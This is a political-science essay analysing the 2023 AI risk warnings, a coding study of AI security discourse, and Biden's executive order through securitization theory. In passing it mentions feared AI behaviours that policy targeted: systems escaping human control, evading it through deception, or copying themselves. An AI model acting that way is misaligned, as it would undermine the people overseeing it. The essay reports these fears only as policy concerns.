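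This reading best fits the March letter, which made a specific demand that its addressees could meet or decline. It fits the year as a whole much less well. Scientists were divided over the claim that AI might endanger humanity, and the public broadly agreed with it. The European parliamentarians rejected the pause but asked for a summit, and one took place seven months later. The laboratories and governments refused the proposed measure, but "refused" poorly describes how most audiences responded to the claim.

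### Evidence that would overturn the verdict

Records from the laboratories could weaken this reading the most. Reiner believed the companies had slowed down somewhat, though he admitted nobody outside them could know. If OpenAI's internal papers showed that it had put off training GPT-5 because of the letter, the most important company in the first audience would have complied while denying it in public. Papers that gave only commercial or technical reasons for the gap would strengthen the case for refusal.

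Government papers might show that ministers were ready to order a halt and had the support for it, but decided it was too early. That would count as a successful securitization under the 1998 definition, but not under Salter's.

Whether the move failed also depends on what the Future of Life Institute wanted. In September 2023 Tegmark said that the letter had done more than he expected, and pointed to the Senate hearings and the coming summit in Britain. His remark is weak evidence of the original aim, because people who have just failed to get what they asked for often say such things. But if drafts or correspondence from before March showed that the organisers had asked for a pause mainly to start an argument about regulation, the laboratories' refusal would be little evidence that the move had failed.

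## What the wording of the texts can and cannot show

Defenders of all three readings quote the same few documents from 2023 and often rely heavily on single words, such as "extinction" as evidence that the signatories named a threat to humanity, or "risk-based" as evidence that governments turned that threat into a risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) came closest to testing such arguments in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They studied how American institutions, experts and media present AI as a security issue, and applied the ideas of macrosecuritization and risk to some of the 2023 texts.

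### Twenty-five texts and thirty codes

They chose 25 "speech acts", meaning documents or public statements by people with authority or recognised expertise. These came from the US government, US-based technical and scientific organisations and experts, CNN and *The New York Times*. To find the government texts, they searched the websites of departments such as State and Homeland Security for documents that explicitly linked AI to national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They included texts with mixed or contradictory views to avoid selecting only those that suited a hypothesis.

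Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells then labelled passages with Atlas.ti, a program for analysing texts. They took their first labels, called codes, from securitization theory, added others after a first round of reading, and ended up with thirty. They counted how often each code appeared and which codes occurred together. For example, one sentence in Biden's executive order calls for addressing AI's "most pressing security risks", including those in biotechnology, and "other national security dangers". A reader might give it the codes "security", "risk" and "danger", which would add one to the total for each code and each pair of codes.

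"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarization" (575), "regulation" (457), "protection" (388), "threat" (383), "impact" (293) and "adversary" (255). The high count for "security" means little, since the researchers had searched for government documents about security and similar subjects. It is more interesting that they used "risk" about three times as often as "threat".

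These are some of the pairs they counted:

| | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

Because "risk" is so common, almost everything occurs with it more often than with "threat". Dividing each pair's count by the total for the code at the top of the column roughly corrects for this. "Regulation" then accompanies about 6 per cent of the uses of "risk" and 2 per cent of the uses of "threat", while "security" accompanies about 13 per cent of the uses of "risk" and nearly a quarter of the uses of "threat". So far the figures support the idea that people talk about risks and threats in different ways.

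"Militarization" fits less well. It accompanies between 2 and 3 per cent of the uses of each word, so it hardly distinguishes them, although it is more closely tied to "adversary". It never occurs with "catastrophic". In these texts, the passages about catastrophe were separate from those about military power, as one would expect if Sears was right that fear for humanity and fear of a rival are competing accounts of a danger.

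### The verdicts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells rely most on comparing the executive order with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. In the order, "risk" makes up 42.24 per cent of all codings. "Regulation" makes up 20.32 per cent of codings in the order and 3.34 per cent in the report, while "militarization" makes up 1.60 per cent in the order and 10.67 per cent in the report. They also counted 696 references to China in the report. They conclude that the order presents AI as a risk and the commission presents it as a threat.

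A report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, had an even stronger military focus, with "militarization" making up 43.7 per cent of the codes assigned to it.

They do not go so far as to call the executive order normal politics because, in their view, it treats AI as more serious than ordinary risks and names national security as something AI could harm. They classify only two of the 25 texts as normal politics. One is a September 2024 State Department statement, in which they found no hostile power, no military language and nothing in need of protection.

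The scientists' texts mostly concerned humanity as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the May statement as a threat-based macrosecuritization because its signatories spoke of extinction, said preventing it should be a global priority and compared AI with nuclear war. They classify the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, issued after meetings near Oxford and in Beijing and Venice, as risk-based macrosecuritizations. The scientists at those meetings also described an existential danger to humanity, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read them as wanting governments to handle it through regulation and research, without extraordinary measures.

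The classification therefore depends on both who needs protection and what kind of danger they face. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* presents a threat to the United States and its allies, while the executive order mostly presents risks to the United States. The May statement presents a threat to humanity, and the Oxford statement presents a risk to humanity. Macrosecuritization concerns the scale of the danger and riskification its kind, so an analyst can apply both terms to a single text. Corry would object to the term "risk-based macrosecuritization", but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells follow Rhinard and colleagues, who allow a securitization to be based on either threat or risk.

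The study also uses "macrosecuritization" for what a writer does in a text. Under the 1998 definition, the May and Oxford statements were securitizing moves on behalf of humanity. The study does not establish whether anyone accepted them, so it cannot show whether they partly succeeded or failed.

Its classification of the May statement does matter to the second reading, though, because riskification requires that someone changed the form of the danger. If the 22-word statement already presented the danger as a risk, officials may have adopted the signatories' terms rather than changed them.

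### Checking the study

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not list their 25 texts. The ones they name date from February 2019 to September 2024, and only a few are from the months of the warnings. They do not cite the pause letter, which is a serious gap for anyone using the study to judge 2023, because the letter contained the year's best-known demand for a halt.

The corpus is also almost entirely American. That suits a study of the United States, but Sears's theory depends on whether rival great powers share a fear, and American documents cannot show what the Chinese government thought. The researchers studied press articles as a source of security talk and did not look for evidence of how audiences responded, such as whether readers believed the articles.

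They also say that even press articles opposing the idea of an existential danger treat humanity as the thing under threat. Their example is a piece from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whose title is a request not to call AI an existential threat. In the sentence they quote, the writer asks for regulation of real risks "and not fictional ones", and does not mention humanity. In securitization theory, this is a rejection of the securitizing move. Counting it as another example of macrosecuritization makes agreement look wider than it was.

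The percentages also need care. The researchers assigned the codes by reading rather than by counting words, but they report no test of whether a second reader would have assigned the same ones. The type of document also affects the result. An executive order gives instructions to agencies, so "regulation" will come up often in it whatever the president fears, and a commission on national security will write about armed forces. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells partly recognise this, since they attribute the difference mainly to the mandates of the two institutions. If they are right, the figures reflect what each institution was for more than how its members understood AI.

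They also suggest that politics may explain the difference, because most of the threat-based texts appeared under Donald Trump and most of the risk-based ones under Biden. They call this inconclusive, and doubt about the date of one document weakens it further. They cite the commission's report as the interim report of November 2019, but that report has roughly a hundred pages, so 696 references would mean about seven to a page. The commission's final report has more than 750 pages and is a likelier source for the figure, but it came out in March 2021, when Biden was already president. If they counted the final report, their clearest example of threat language appeared under Biden, although the commissioners had done most of their work under Trump. This would favour the institutional explanation over the political one.

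Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a second slip when they say that the Center for AI Safety published the statements from the International Dialogues. For the Oxford meeting, the Center for Human-Compatible AI lists itself, the non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation as partners. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the Safe AI Forum, a project of FAR AI, held the Beijing meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. For Venice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* lists the Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute. The Center for AI Safety, which did publish the May statement, appears in none of these lists.

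The misattribution affects the argument because the speaker's identity matters in securitization theory. It makes a single American non-profit seem to have produced both the threat-based and the risk-based version of the warning. The study also discusses the Dialogues under organisations and experts based in the United States, but Chinese scientists helped convene the first meeting and a Chinese institute co-hosted the second. Correctly attributed, these statements show scientists from both rival powers making the same move together.

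The Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which employs both researchers, funded the study. An organisation devoted to such risks has an interest in governments taking them seriously, and the researchers recommend that governments do so through risk management and, in time, ordinary policy. Nothing suggests that the funder influenced the coding, but the coder has a lot of discretion in deciding whether a passage is about a "risk" or a "threat". The researchers also thank Gideon Futerman, who had applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essay a year earlier, so the two applications of that theory to AI are not fully independent.

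### Five questions for five texts

A reader can avoid some of these problems by asking the same questions about every text and answering them in words. What is in danger? What causes the danger? How urgent is it? What do the writers want done, and who should do it?

The signatories of the March letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". The dangers they listed vary widely in scale. They asked whether machines should flood people with propaganda, take away all the jobs, replace humans or leave civilization out of human control. Only the last two could threaten the survival of the species. The signatories attributed these dangers to a race between laboratories and a lack of planning, which are close to what Corry means by the conditions that make harm possible.

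The signatories' main request, however, was an emergency measure. They wanted an immediate halt that outsiders could verify and that governments would be ready to impose. The laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, a system of audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. Because the letter combines an emergency measure with ordinary regulation, a reader can quote it as evidence of either.

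The signatories thought even the pause had precedents. In a footnote they listed human cloning, changes to heritable human DNA and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, as work that society had paused before. The American government stopped funding some gain-of-function research in 2014 and resumed it under a new review system in 2017. Few people remember that as an emergency. Whether the requested pause was an extraordinary measure therefore depends partly on its scale, and the text alone does not settle this.

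The May statement is clearest on the first question, what is at stake, because its signatories warned of extinction. They did not explain how AI would cause it, and their request was vague and addressed to nobody in particular.

The Oxford statement is the most detailed of the three warnings. The scientists thought terrorists might soon use AI to help develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control. They placed the existential risk "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to monitor large data centres and require registration of models above a certain capability level, including copies that anyone can download. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

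They went further still on systems that cross agreed "red lines", saying governments should require developers to shut down these systems and all copies of them at once. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines. Stuart Russell, one of the convenors, said in the press release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI that if developers can't show that a system is safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the March letter, Russell's rule has no end date, so a laboratory that could not meet it would have to stop permanently.

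This is hard to reconcile with the verdict that the Dialogues statements avoid extraordinary measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves write that a system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI above some level would probably require a prior securitization, and the Oxford scientists requested much of such a system. The verdict has some support from aviation and medicines, where companies must also prove safety before they sell anything and nobody speaks of an emergency. But the scientists, though they described the danger as a risk, asked for something much closer to emergency powers over an industry. No government in 2023 regulated the training of AI models the way aviation and medicines are regulated, and the scientists wanted these powers because they believed that humanity's survival might be at stake.

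The Oxford scientists also issued their statement in Chinese, with different wording. In English, they believed that AI "may pose" an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades; in the Chinese version, it *will* pose one. In English, the scientists asked developers to demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction", but in Chinese they asked developers to prove it in order to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licence. The translators may not have intended these differences, but a scholar who coded the Chinese version might find a more certain danger and a stronger demand than one who coded the English.

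The two government texts cover some of the same dangers alongside other subjects. The opening paragraph of the White House's order mentions fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition before national security. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI and only later turns to catastrophic harm.

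| Text of 2023 | What is in danger | Source of the danger | Urgency | Request | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | Society and humanity, from jobs to control of civilization | A race to build systems nobody understands | Stop immediately | Six-month halt, then audits, liability and new regulators | Laboratories, and governments if laboratories refuse |
| Extinction statement, May | The human species | AI, with no mechanism given | A global priority, with no date | Mitigation, with no measure named | Nobody in particular |
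| Executive order, October | National security, workers, consumers and civil rights | Irresponsible use and models with dangerous abilities | "Highest urgency", with deadlines for agencies | Standards, tests and reports on the largest models | Mostly federal agencies, and some developers |
| Oxford statement, October | Humanity, and existing institutions | Misuse, and systems beyond human control | Misuse is near, existential risk within decades | Registration, monitoring and shutdown at red lines | Governments and developers |
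| Bletchley Declaration, November | People everywhere and their rights | Misuse of the most capable models, or loss of control over them | "Especially urgent" to understand the risks | Shared research, national policies and safety testing | The signatory governments, and developers |

Anyone who treats urgent language as a sign of threat politics would misclassify several of the five texts. Biden's officials wrote of the highest urgency in a document that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells rightly associate with regulation, and the governments at Bletchley wanted to do research quickly. The May signatories feared the worst outcome but set no timetable.

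The requests differ more, but part of the difference comes from the writers' positions. People who sign a petition ask others to act and take on little of the burden themselves. Officials who draft an order or a declaration commit their own governments, so they have reason to promise less. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes Biden's order as applying mainly to government. Officials may therefore have chosen reports and standards over the halt that petitioners demanded because they saw the danger differently, or only because they had to carry out what they wrote.

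The column on what is in danger offers somewhat better evidence. The May and Oxford statements describe a threat to humanity's survival, and the March letter arguably does too. The two texts that governments issued do not list survival as a distinct object in danger. Officials had read the warnings, and von der Leyen and others had quoted them, so the omission was probably a choice. But 28 governments had to agree on every word of the declaration, and "catastrophic" may have been the strongest word they could all accept.

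### "Risk of extinction"

The word "threat" does not appear in the May statement, the Oxford statement or the main text of the pause letter. "Risk" appears thirteen times across the three, once as a verb. On vocabulary alone, all three warnings would count as risk language, most of all the May statement, because two of its 22 words are "risk" or "risks".

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nevertheless classed that statement as threat-based, with good reason, since extinction is clearly an existential threat. But they reached this verdict from the statement's meaning, whereas they supported their verdict on the executive order with the share of passages about risk. If they had judged both texts by their share of risk language, the two would have looked alike.

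The phrase "risk of extinction" combines the vocabularies of securitization and riskification. Extinction would destroy the thing to be protected, as the classical theory of securitization requires. But "risk" presents extinction as a possibility, and "mitigating" suggests that people can make it less likely without ruling it out. The sentence's two examples, pandemics and nuclear war, don't help to choose between the theories. Only nuclear war involves an enemy. Governments have used emergency powers against pandemics, but they have also managed both dangers for decades through inspections, stockpiles and routine planning.

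Reporters quickly replaced "risk" with "threat". On the day of the statement, Roose (2023) wrote in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that AI might one day pose "an existential threat to humanity", then quoted the sentence about risk. Vincent made the same substitution for Australian readers in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. Mila, whose founder signed the March letter, had already changed the letter's "profound risks" to "serious threats". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety used both words in the phrase "the risk that future AIs could pose a threat to human existence". None of them seems to have thought the change of word altered the message. Since Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells took their press texts partly from *The New York Times*, some of the threat language in those texts could be the reporters' own.

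The organisers also had reasons for their wording that were unrelated to a theory of security. Hendrycks told Roose that he kept the text short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies, and because he thought a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said they wanted to "open up discussion" because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, which announced the text, expresses the hope of bringing the subject into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can state without seeming extreme. Hendrycks deliberately left out what the signatories wanted governments to do, so an analyst cannot infer it from the sentence.

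The same caution applies to the March letter. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledged within days that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent". Struckman and Kupiec's interviews support this.

Calling extinction a risk does not necessarily make it sound calmer. Bareis and colleagues recall the usual formula, in which risk is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If a dam has a one in a hundred chance of failing and its failure would kill 1,000 people, the expected loss is ten deaths. If AI has a one in ten thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 800,000 deaths, although the disaster is a hundred times less likely. The loss is so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify drastic action, and nobody knows the probability for AI.

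Bareis and colleagues found many such calculations in the academic papers they reviewed. They argue that the figures appear precise and objective, and that claiming to have measured how far a step would reduce the danger implies a demand to take it. Other papers in their review described AI as suddenly running out of control, which suggests that people have little time to act. So writers can use the language of risk to create the sense of emergency that securitization theorists associate with threats. This weakens any argument that the word "risk" by itself indicates calm, long-term management.

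### Judging the claim instead of classifying it

Westerstrand and others (2024) also studied the language of the warnings, but they asked whether the claim deserved acceptance. They drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that a speaker who wants to reach an honest understanding with others implicitly claims that their statement is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by the norms that apply. If one of these claims fails, listeners may conclude that the speaker is trying to get something by means other than the better argument, which Habermas calls strategic action.

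Westerstrand and others applied the test to the "existential threat argument", the claim that an AI more intelligent than people is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could cause human extinction if nobody controls it. They judge that it does badly on all three counts. They consider it unscientific because it assumes that intelligence could arise from computation, an assumption they think confuses a living person with the workings of a brain. They question its sincerity because many of those who make it would profit from the technology. They also find its norms too Western and too dependent on longtermism, the view that today's decisions should give very heavy weight to the distant future.

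Their first objection applies to only part of the 2023 record. A system could help someone make a weapon, or evade the people running it, without being conscious or understanding anything, and the Oxford scientists' demands did not depend on its having a mind. The second objection is stronger against company heads than against university scientists, who had less to gain commercially. Westerstrand and others admit that they can't see anyone's intentions and that some speakers are probably sincere, though a sincere speaker can also profit from a warning.

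Westerstrand and others do not distinguish between threat and risk. They treat the March letter and the May statement as part of the same argument, whereas Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would sort such warnings by whether they follow a logic of threat or of risk. The two studies also lead to different advice. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells hope that governments will treat catastrophic AI as a risk and gradually bring it into ordinary policy. Westerstrand and others would see this as diverting money and staff to a danger that may not exist, at the expense of people whom AI is already harming.

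Securitization theorists set aside whether a claim is true or sincere, the questions that most interest Westerstrand and others, because a false or insincere claim can still persuade an audience. But an audience can reject a claim because it suspects the speakers, so Westerstrand and others' objection about sincerity may help explain why some listeners rejected the warning. They also report evidence of how one government responded, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's study does not include.

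In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, read the May statement to the UN General Assembly and called it an "expert consensus", although many experts disagreed with it. In the same month, according to Westerstrand and others, his government dissolved its independent advisory board on AI ethics without a public announcement. Its new AI taskforce was recruiting people with experience at the Center for AI Safety and similar organisations. These events suggest that the warning had persuaded people who controlled funding and appointments, and they are stronger evidence than the words "risk" or "threat" in a speech.

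The texts still do not show what kind of acceptance this was. Dowden told the Assembly that technology companies "must not mark their own homework". Westerstrand and others reply that the British government was letting the companies choose what to have checked. Both sides quote the same speech, but reading it more closely would not settle their disagreement about what the government was prepared to make the companies do.

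## Did the warnings produce measures outside normal politics?

Unlike the British government, the American government imposed legal requirements on AI companies in 2023, through one section of President Biden's executive order. That section is the best candidate for an extraordinary measure, but whether it qualifies depends partly on what the order required and partly on how scholars define a successful securitization.

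### Who decides what is extraordinary

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) gave two answers to whether a securitization requires emergency measures. In one passage, they say it consists of an existential threat, emergency action and the breaking of rules. In another, they say nobody has to adopt an emergency measure as long as the claim makes one legitimate. In *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* (2016), Floyd reconciles these passages by reading them as stages. A securitization exists once the relevant audience accepts that there is an existential threat, but it succeeds only when extraordinary measures follow.

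Rita Floyd, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, thinks scholars should not set this standard. The founders of the theory held that an issue becomes a security issue when people treat it as one, yet by their standard an official who believes she is making security policy is mistaken if her measures are too mild. Floyd prefers to go by what practitioners do. For her, a securitization succeeds when someone with the power to act identifies a threat that justifies a response, that person or a subordinate changes their behaviour, and the person with the power to act gives the threat as the reason. The measures may be ordinary, and the threat need not endanger anyone's survival.

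Floyd also drops audience acceptance as a condition, because a securitization can fail with it and succeed without it. Suppose a government had warned the laboratories in March 2023 that it would halt their largest training runs unless they did so themselves. If the laboratories had complied, the warning would have worked, but the securitization would have failed by Floyd's definition because the government would have had nothing left to do. The securitization would have succeeded if they had refused and the government had then acted.

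The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety could not order anyone to stop, so in Floyd's terms they made "securitizing requests" rather than securitizing moves. An analyst who follows her should look for a government that itself named the danger, took a new measure and gave the danger as its reason.

This approach makes securitization hard to distinguish from policymaking in general. Michael Williams, another securitization scholar, had already asked whether minor regulatory changes should count as securitization just because officials describe them in the language of security. Floyd replies that the blurred boundary troubles only scholars who think they understand security better than practitioners do. That reply is less convincing for 2023, when governments had good reason to present modest steps as major ones.

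Scholars who keep the stricter standard can use Floyd's account of what is exceptional in a liberal democracy. Few such governments now suspend the law in an emergency. Instead, they pass new laws that only the threat makes acceptable, grant new emergency powers, or use existing security agencies and emergency laws on an issue they have not handled that way before. Floyd counts these measures as exceptional, and anything a government can do under its existing non-emergency laws as ordinary.

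In her later work on the ethics of securitization, Floyd (2022) used a stricter standard, focusing on conduct that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence involved. In *When is securitization morally required*, she uses "politicization" to mean putting concrete but ordinary measures in place. The 2023 measures could therefore count as securitization under her 2016 definition but as politicization in her later work.

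### What the signatories wanted and what governments did

The signatories of the March letter got neither the six-month pause nor the government moratorium they had asked for. Instead, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023. Eight more joined in September, bringing the total to the 15 that the White House (2023) cited when it announced the executive order. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft.

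Where these promises applied to particular models, they covered only future models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others already available. The signatories of the March letter had wanted to halt the training of much the same systems. The companies agreed to examine these systems but kept building them. The promises were not legally binding, and the government did not suspend any ordinary rules to obtain them.

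In April 2023 the British government set aside an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and its chair reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers can create and fund a taskforce in any year, even if these arrangements resembled an emergency response. The initial funding was less than 0.01 per cent of public spending, and ministers needed no new powers when they later turned the taskforce towards safety research.

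### What the executive order required

Biden's order contained a legal duty. Section 4.2 of the text sent to Congress, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The definition's three examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

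Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the standards agency NIST had written guidance on such tests, companies had to report any they had run on subjects including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the possibility that a model might copy itself.

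Officials used the amount of computation as a rough measure of danger. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and total power. One criterion for a cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about eleven and a half days.

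Epoch AI later estimated that training GPT-4 had used roughly a fifth of the computation allowed under that threshold, and training the largest version of Gemini about half. By these estimates, the drafters had set the general threshold above the leading models of 2023.

Biden described a stronger duty than the order imposed. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he said that companies would have to prove their most powerful systems safe "before allowing them to be used", which would have been a licensing system. Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report their results but gave nobody the power to refuse permission for training or release. Connecticut Public's *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI* (2023) notes an overall lack of enforcement power, which White House officials said Congress would have to supply.

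### The argument that the order was extraordinary

The argument rests mainly on the law Biden used, the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 so that the government could make industry meet the needs of the Korean War. Biden said at the signing that the government uses it "in the most urgent of moments", and gave war and the development of COVID vaccines as examples. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) has a similar remark in its headline, "We can't move at a normal government pace". Floyd counts the use of an existing emergency law on a new issue as exceptional, and the training of AI models was a new issue for the Act.

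Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that Biden went beyond what the Act allows. In her view, the Act exists to secure the supply of things the country needs for its defence, and AI was not in short supply. One clause lets the president demand information, but only to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support national defence. Mehra thinks Biden was really collecting information for future regulation and using an emergency power against a speculative danger.

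If she is right, the president bypassed Congress by stretching a defence law, which is close to what Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde meant by breaking free of rules. Her argument should be treated with some caution because she was a law student writing for the Mercatus Center, a research institute that generally favours free markets, and she thought the reporting duty was bad policy as well as bad law. No court had ruled on the question when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

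### The argument that it was normal politics

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not think the reporting duty needed securitization, because makers of medicines and aircraft already accept such requirements as standard practice. They think compulsory registration, monitoring and control of every AI above a certain capability would require securitization.

The comparison is fair about the burden on companies. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until regulators approve it, whereas an AI company only had to send in reports. The comparison is less convincing about procedure. Congress passed the main American drug law in 1938 through ordinary legislation, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people. Biden instead used an existing statute written for another purpose.

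The example of medicines also raises doubts about where Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw the line between ordinary and extraordinary measures. Governments register, monitor and control medicines and aircraft without treating either as a threat to survival, so these powers are not extraordinary in themselves. They might be extraordinary for AI, because officials would be controlling research before a company had a product to sell. But then the test is how far a measure departs from a government's past treatment of an industry, and the reporting duty also departed from it.

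The order also came closer to their line than they suggest. Companies had to notify the government of planned training, report "on an ongoing basis" and disclose the location of large clusters. These requirements amounted to much of a registration system and some monitoring, but the government still had no control over whether a company trained or released a model.

The history of the Defense Production Act supports their view better. The Act covers peacetime as well as emergencies. Gerald Ford used it to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska pipeline. In 2011 the Commerce Department used it to make telecommunications companies disclose foreign-made equipment in their networks, and in 2022 Biden used it to increase the supply of baby formula. Mehra thinks the baby formula order also exceeded the law, but the order shows that a president can invoke the Act without claiming that anyone's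 survival is at stake.

The department treated the AI reports in much the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed adding them to existing regulations on industrial surveys. Companies would have reported every quarter, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau also invited public comment on the proposal, which governments do not usually do in an emergency.

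In 1952 Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. If Biden had similarly seized a data centre, few scholars would doubt that the measure was extraordinary. His actions are better described as fairly ordinary regulation by an unusual legal route, which is weak evidence of a securitization under the strict 1998 definition.

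### Danger to humanity or danger from rivals

An extraordinary measure would support the idea of an incomplete macrosecuritization only if officials adopted it to protect humanity rather than to get ahead of a rival state.

Another part of section 4.2 does rest on a declared national emergency. Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents wide control over foreign transactions during an emergency. He relied on the emergency Barack Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. The Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The provisional threshold again included 10²⁶ operations.

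This is the clearest use of emergency powers in the section, but its targets were foreign hackers. In his letter to Congress, Biden justified it as a response to a threat to US national security, foreign policy and the economy. The chip export controls protected the same referent object. The most drastic proposal that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention would protect it too. In 2024, a commission advising Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. None of these is evidence that a great power had accepted that humanity was under threat.

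The reporting duty for American companies is harder to classify. It covered models that evade human control and tests for self-replication, which correspond to some of the main fears in the warnings. But its drafters justified it on grounds of national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. In his speech, Biden said companies would have to show that their systems posed no security or safety risk "to the American people", and he did not mention extinction.

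The choice of law partly explains this. The Defense Production Act is about national defence, so even officials who feared for humanity would have had to write about American security. Mehra advises that an order aimed at foreign adversaries such as China would be on firmer legal ground. This adds a legal reason to Sears's explanation of why national securitization prevails, since even a president who believed the warnings would have had an incentive to present the danger as a national one.

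Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a measure taken against a rival can still protect everyone. If the US government makes laboratories guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights also become harder for terrorists to steal. That may be a good reason to welcome the policy, but an analyst of the 2023 warning needs to know whether officials had accepted a claim about humanity's survival, and the shared benefit does not show that they had.

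By Floyd's 2016 criteria, Britain is a better case of successful securitization than the United States. In his October speech, Sunak named a danger to humanity and gave it as a reason for the new safety institute, although he also played the danger down. Whether Britain meets the criteria depends on whether Sunak regarded the institute as security policy. If he did, the institute would count as a successful securitization even though it was one of the mildest measures of the year. The 1998 definition would exclude it.

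The warnings may also have influenced these measures less than the dates suggest. Floyd criticises Salter's test of new powers because officials might have adopted the same policy anyway. *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* (Klare 2023) attributes the order to growing public anxiety and notes that it followed the release of ChatGPT. The letters and the order could both have been responses to the same new products.

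### How each reading classifies the measures

| What happened | Incomplete macrosecuritization | Riskification | Failed securitization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments by 15 companies | They acknowledged dangers but did not stop | Testing became part of managing them | They offered promises in place of a halt |
| British taskforce and its £100 million | One government partly accepted the threat | Experts began long-term study of the danger | The taskforce had no power to stop a laboratory |
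| Reports on models above 10²⁶ operations | A great power acted, but for its own security | Officials gathered information before any harm | Developers could still train and release models |
| Emergency powers over foreign cloud customers | National security took priority | A poor fit, since the danger came from hostile foreigners | Irrelevant to the claim about humanity |
| No moratorium | Rivalry made a halt too costly | A halt was the wrong tool for a lasting risk | The audiences with power refused the demand |

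The emergency powers over cloud customers fit riskification badly, and they support the macrosecuritization reading only as an example of what obstructed macrosecuritization. The other rows are consistent with either reading, because officials could have adopted the same reporting duty as a first step towards controlling AI or as the right policy in itself. Drafts of the order might show which view they held, for example if officials had considered requiring a licence for large training runs and dropped the idea for fear of helping China.

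Whether the warning was a failed securitization depends on who the securitizing agent was. Salter's test for success requires that the agent receive new or emergency powers. The organisations behind the letters received none, so they failed that test. If the agent was Biden, the result is less certain, because his administration did gain new information through compulsory reporting.

The 1998 book's looser criterion, which requires only legitimacy, is even harder to apply. The Defense Production Act was already law, so the warnings could have changed only what Biden could do politically. Nobody knows whether companies, courts and voters would have accepted a halt.

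## Does the answer depend on when the episode is taken to end?

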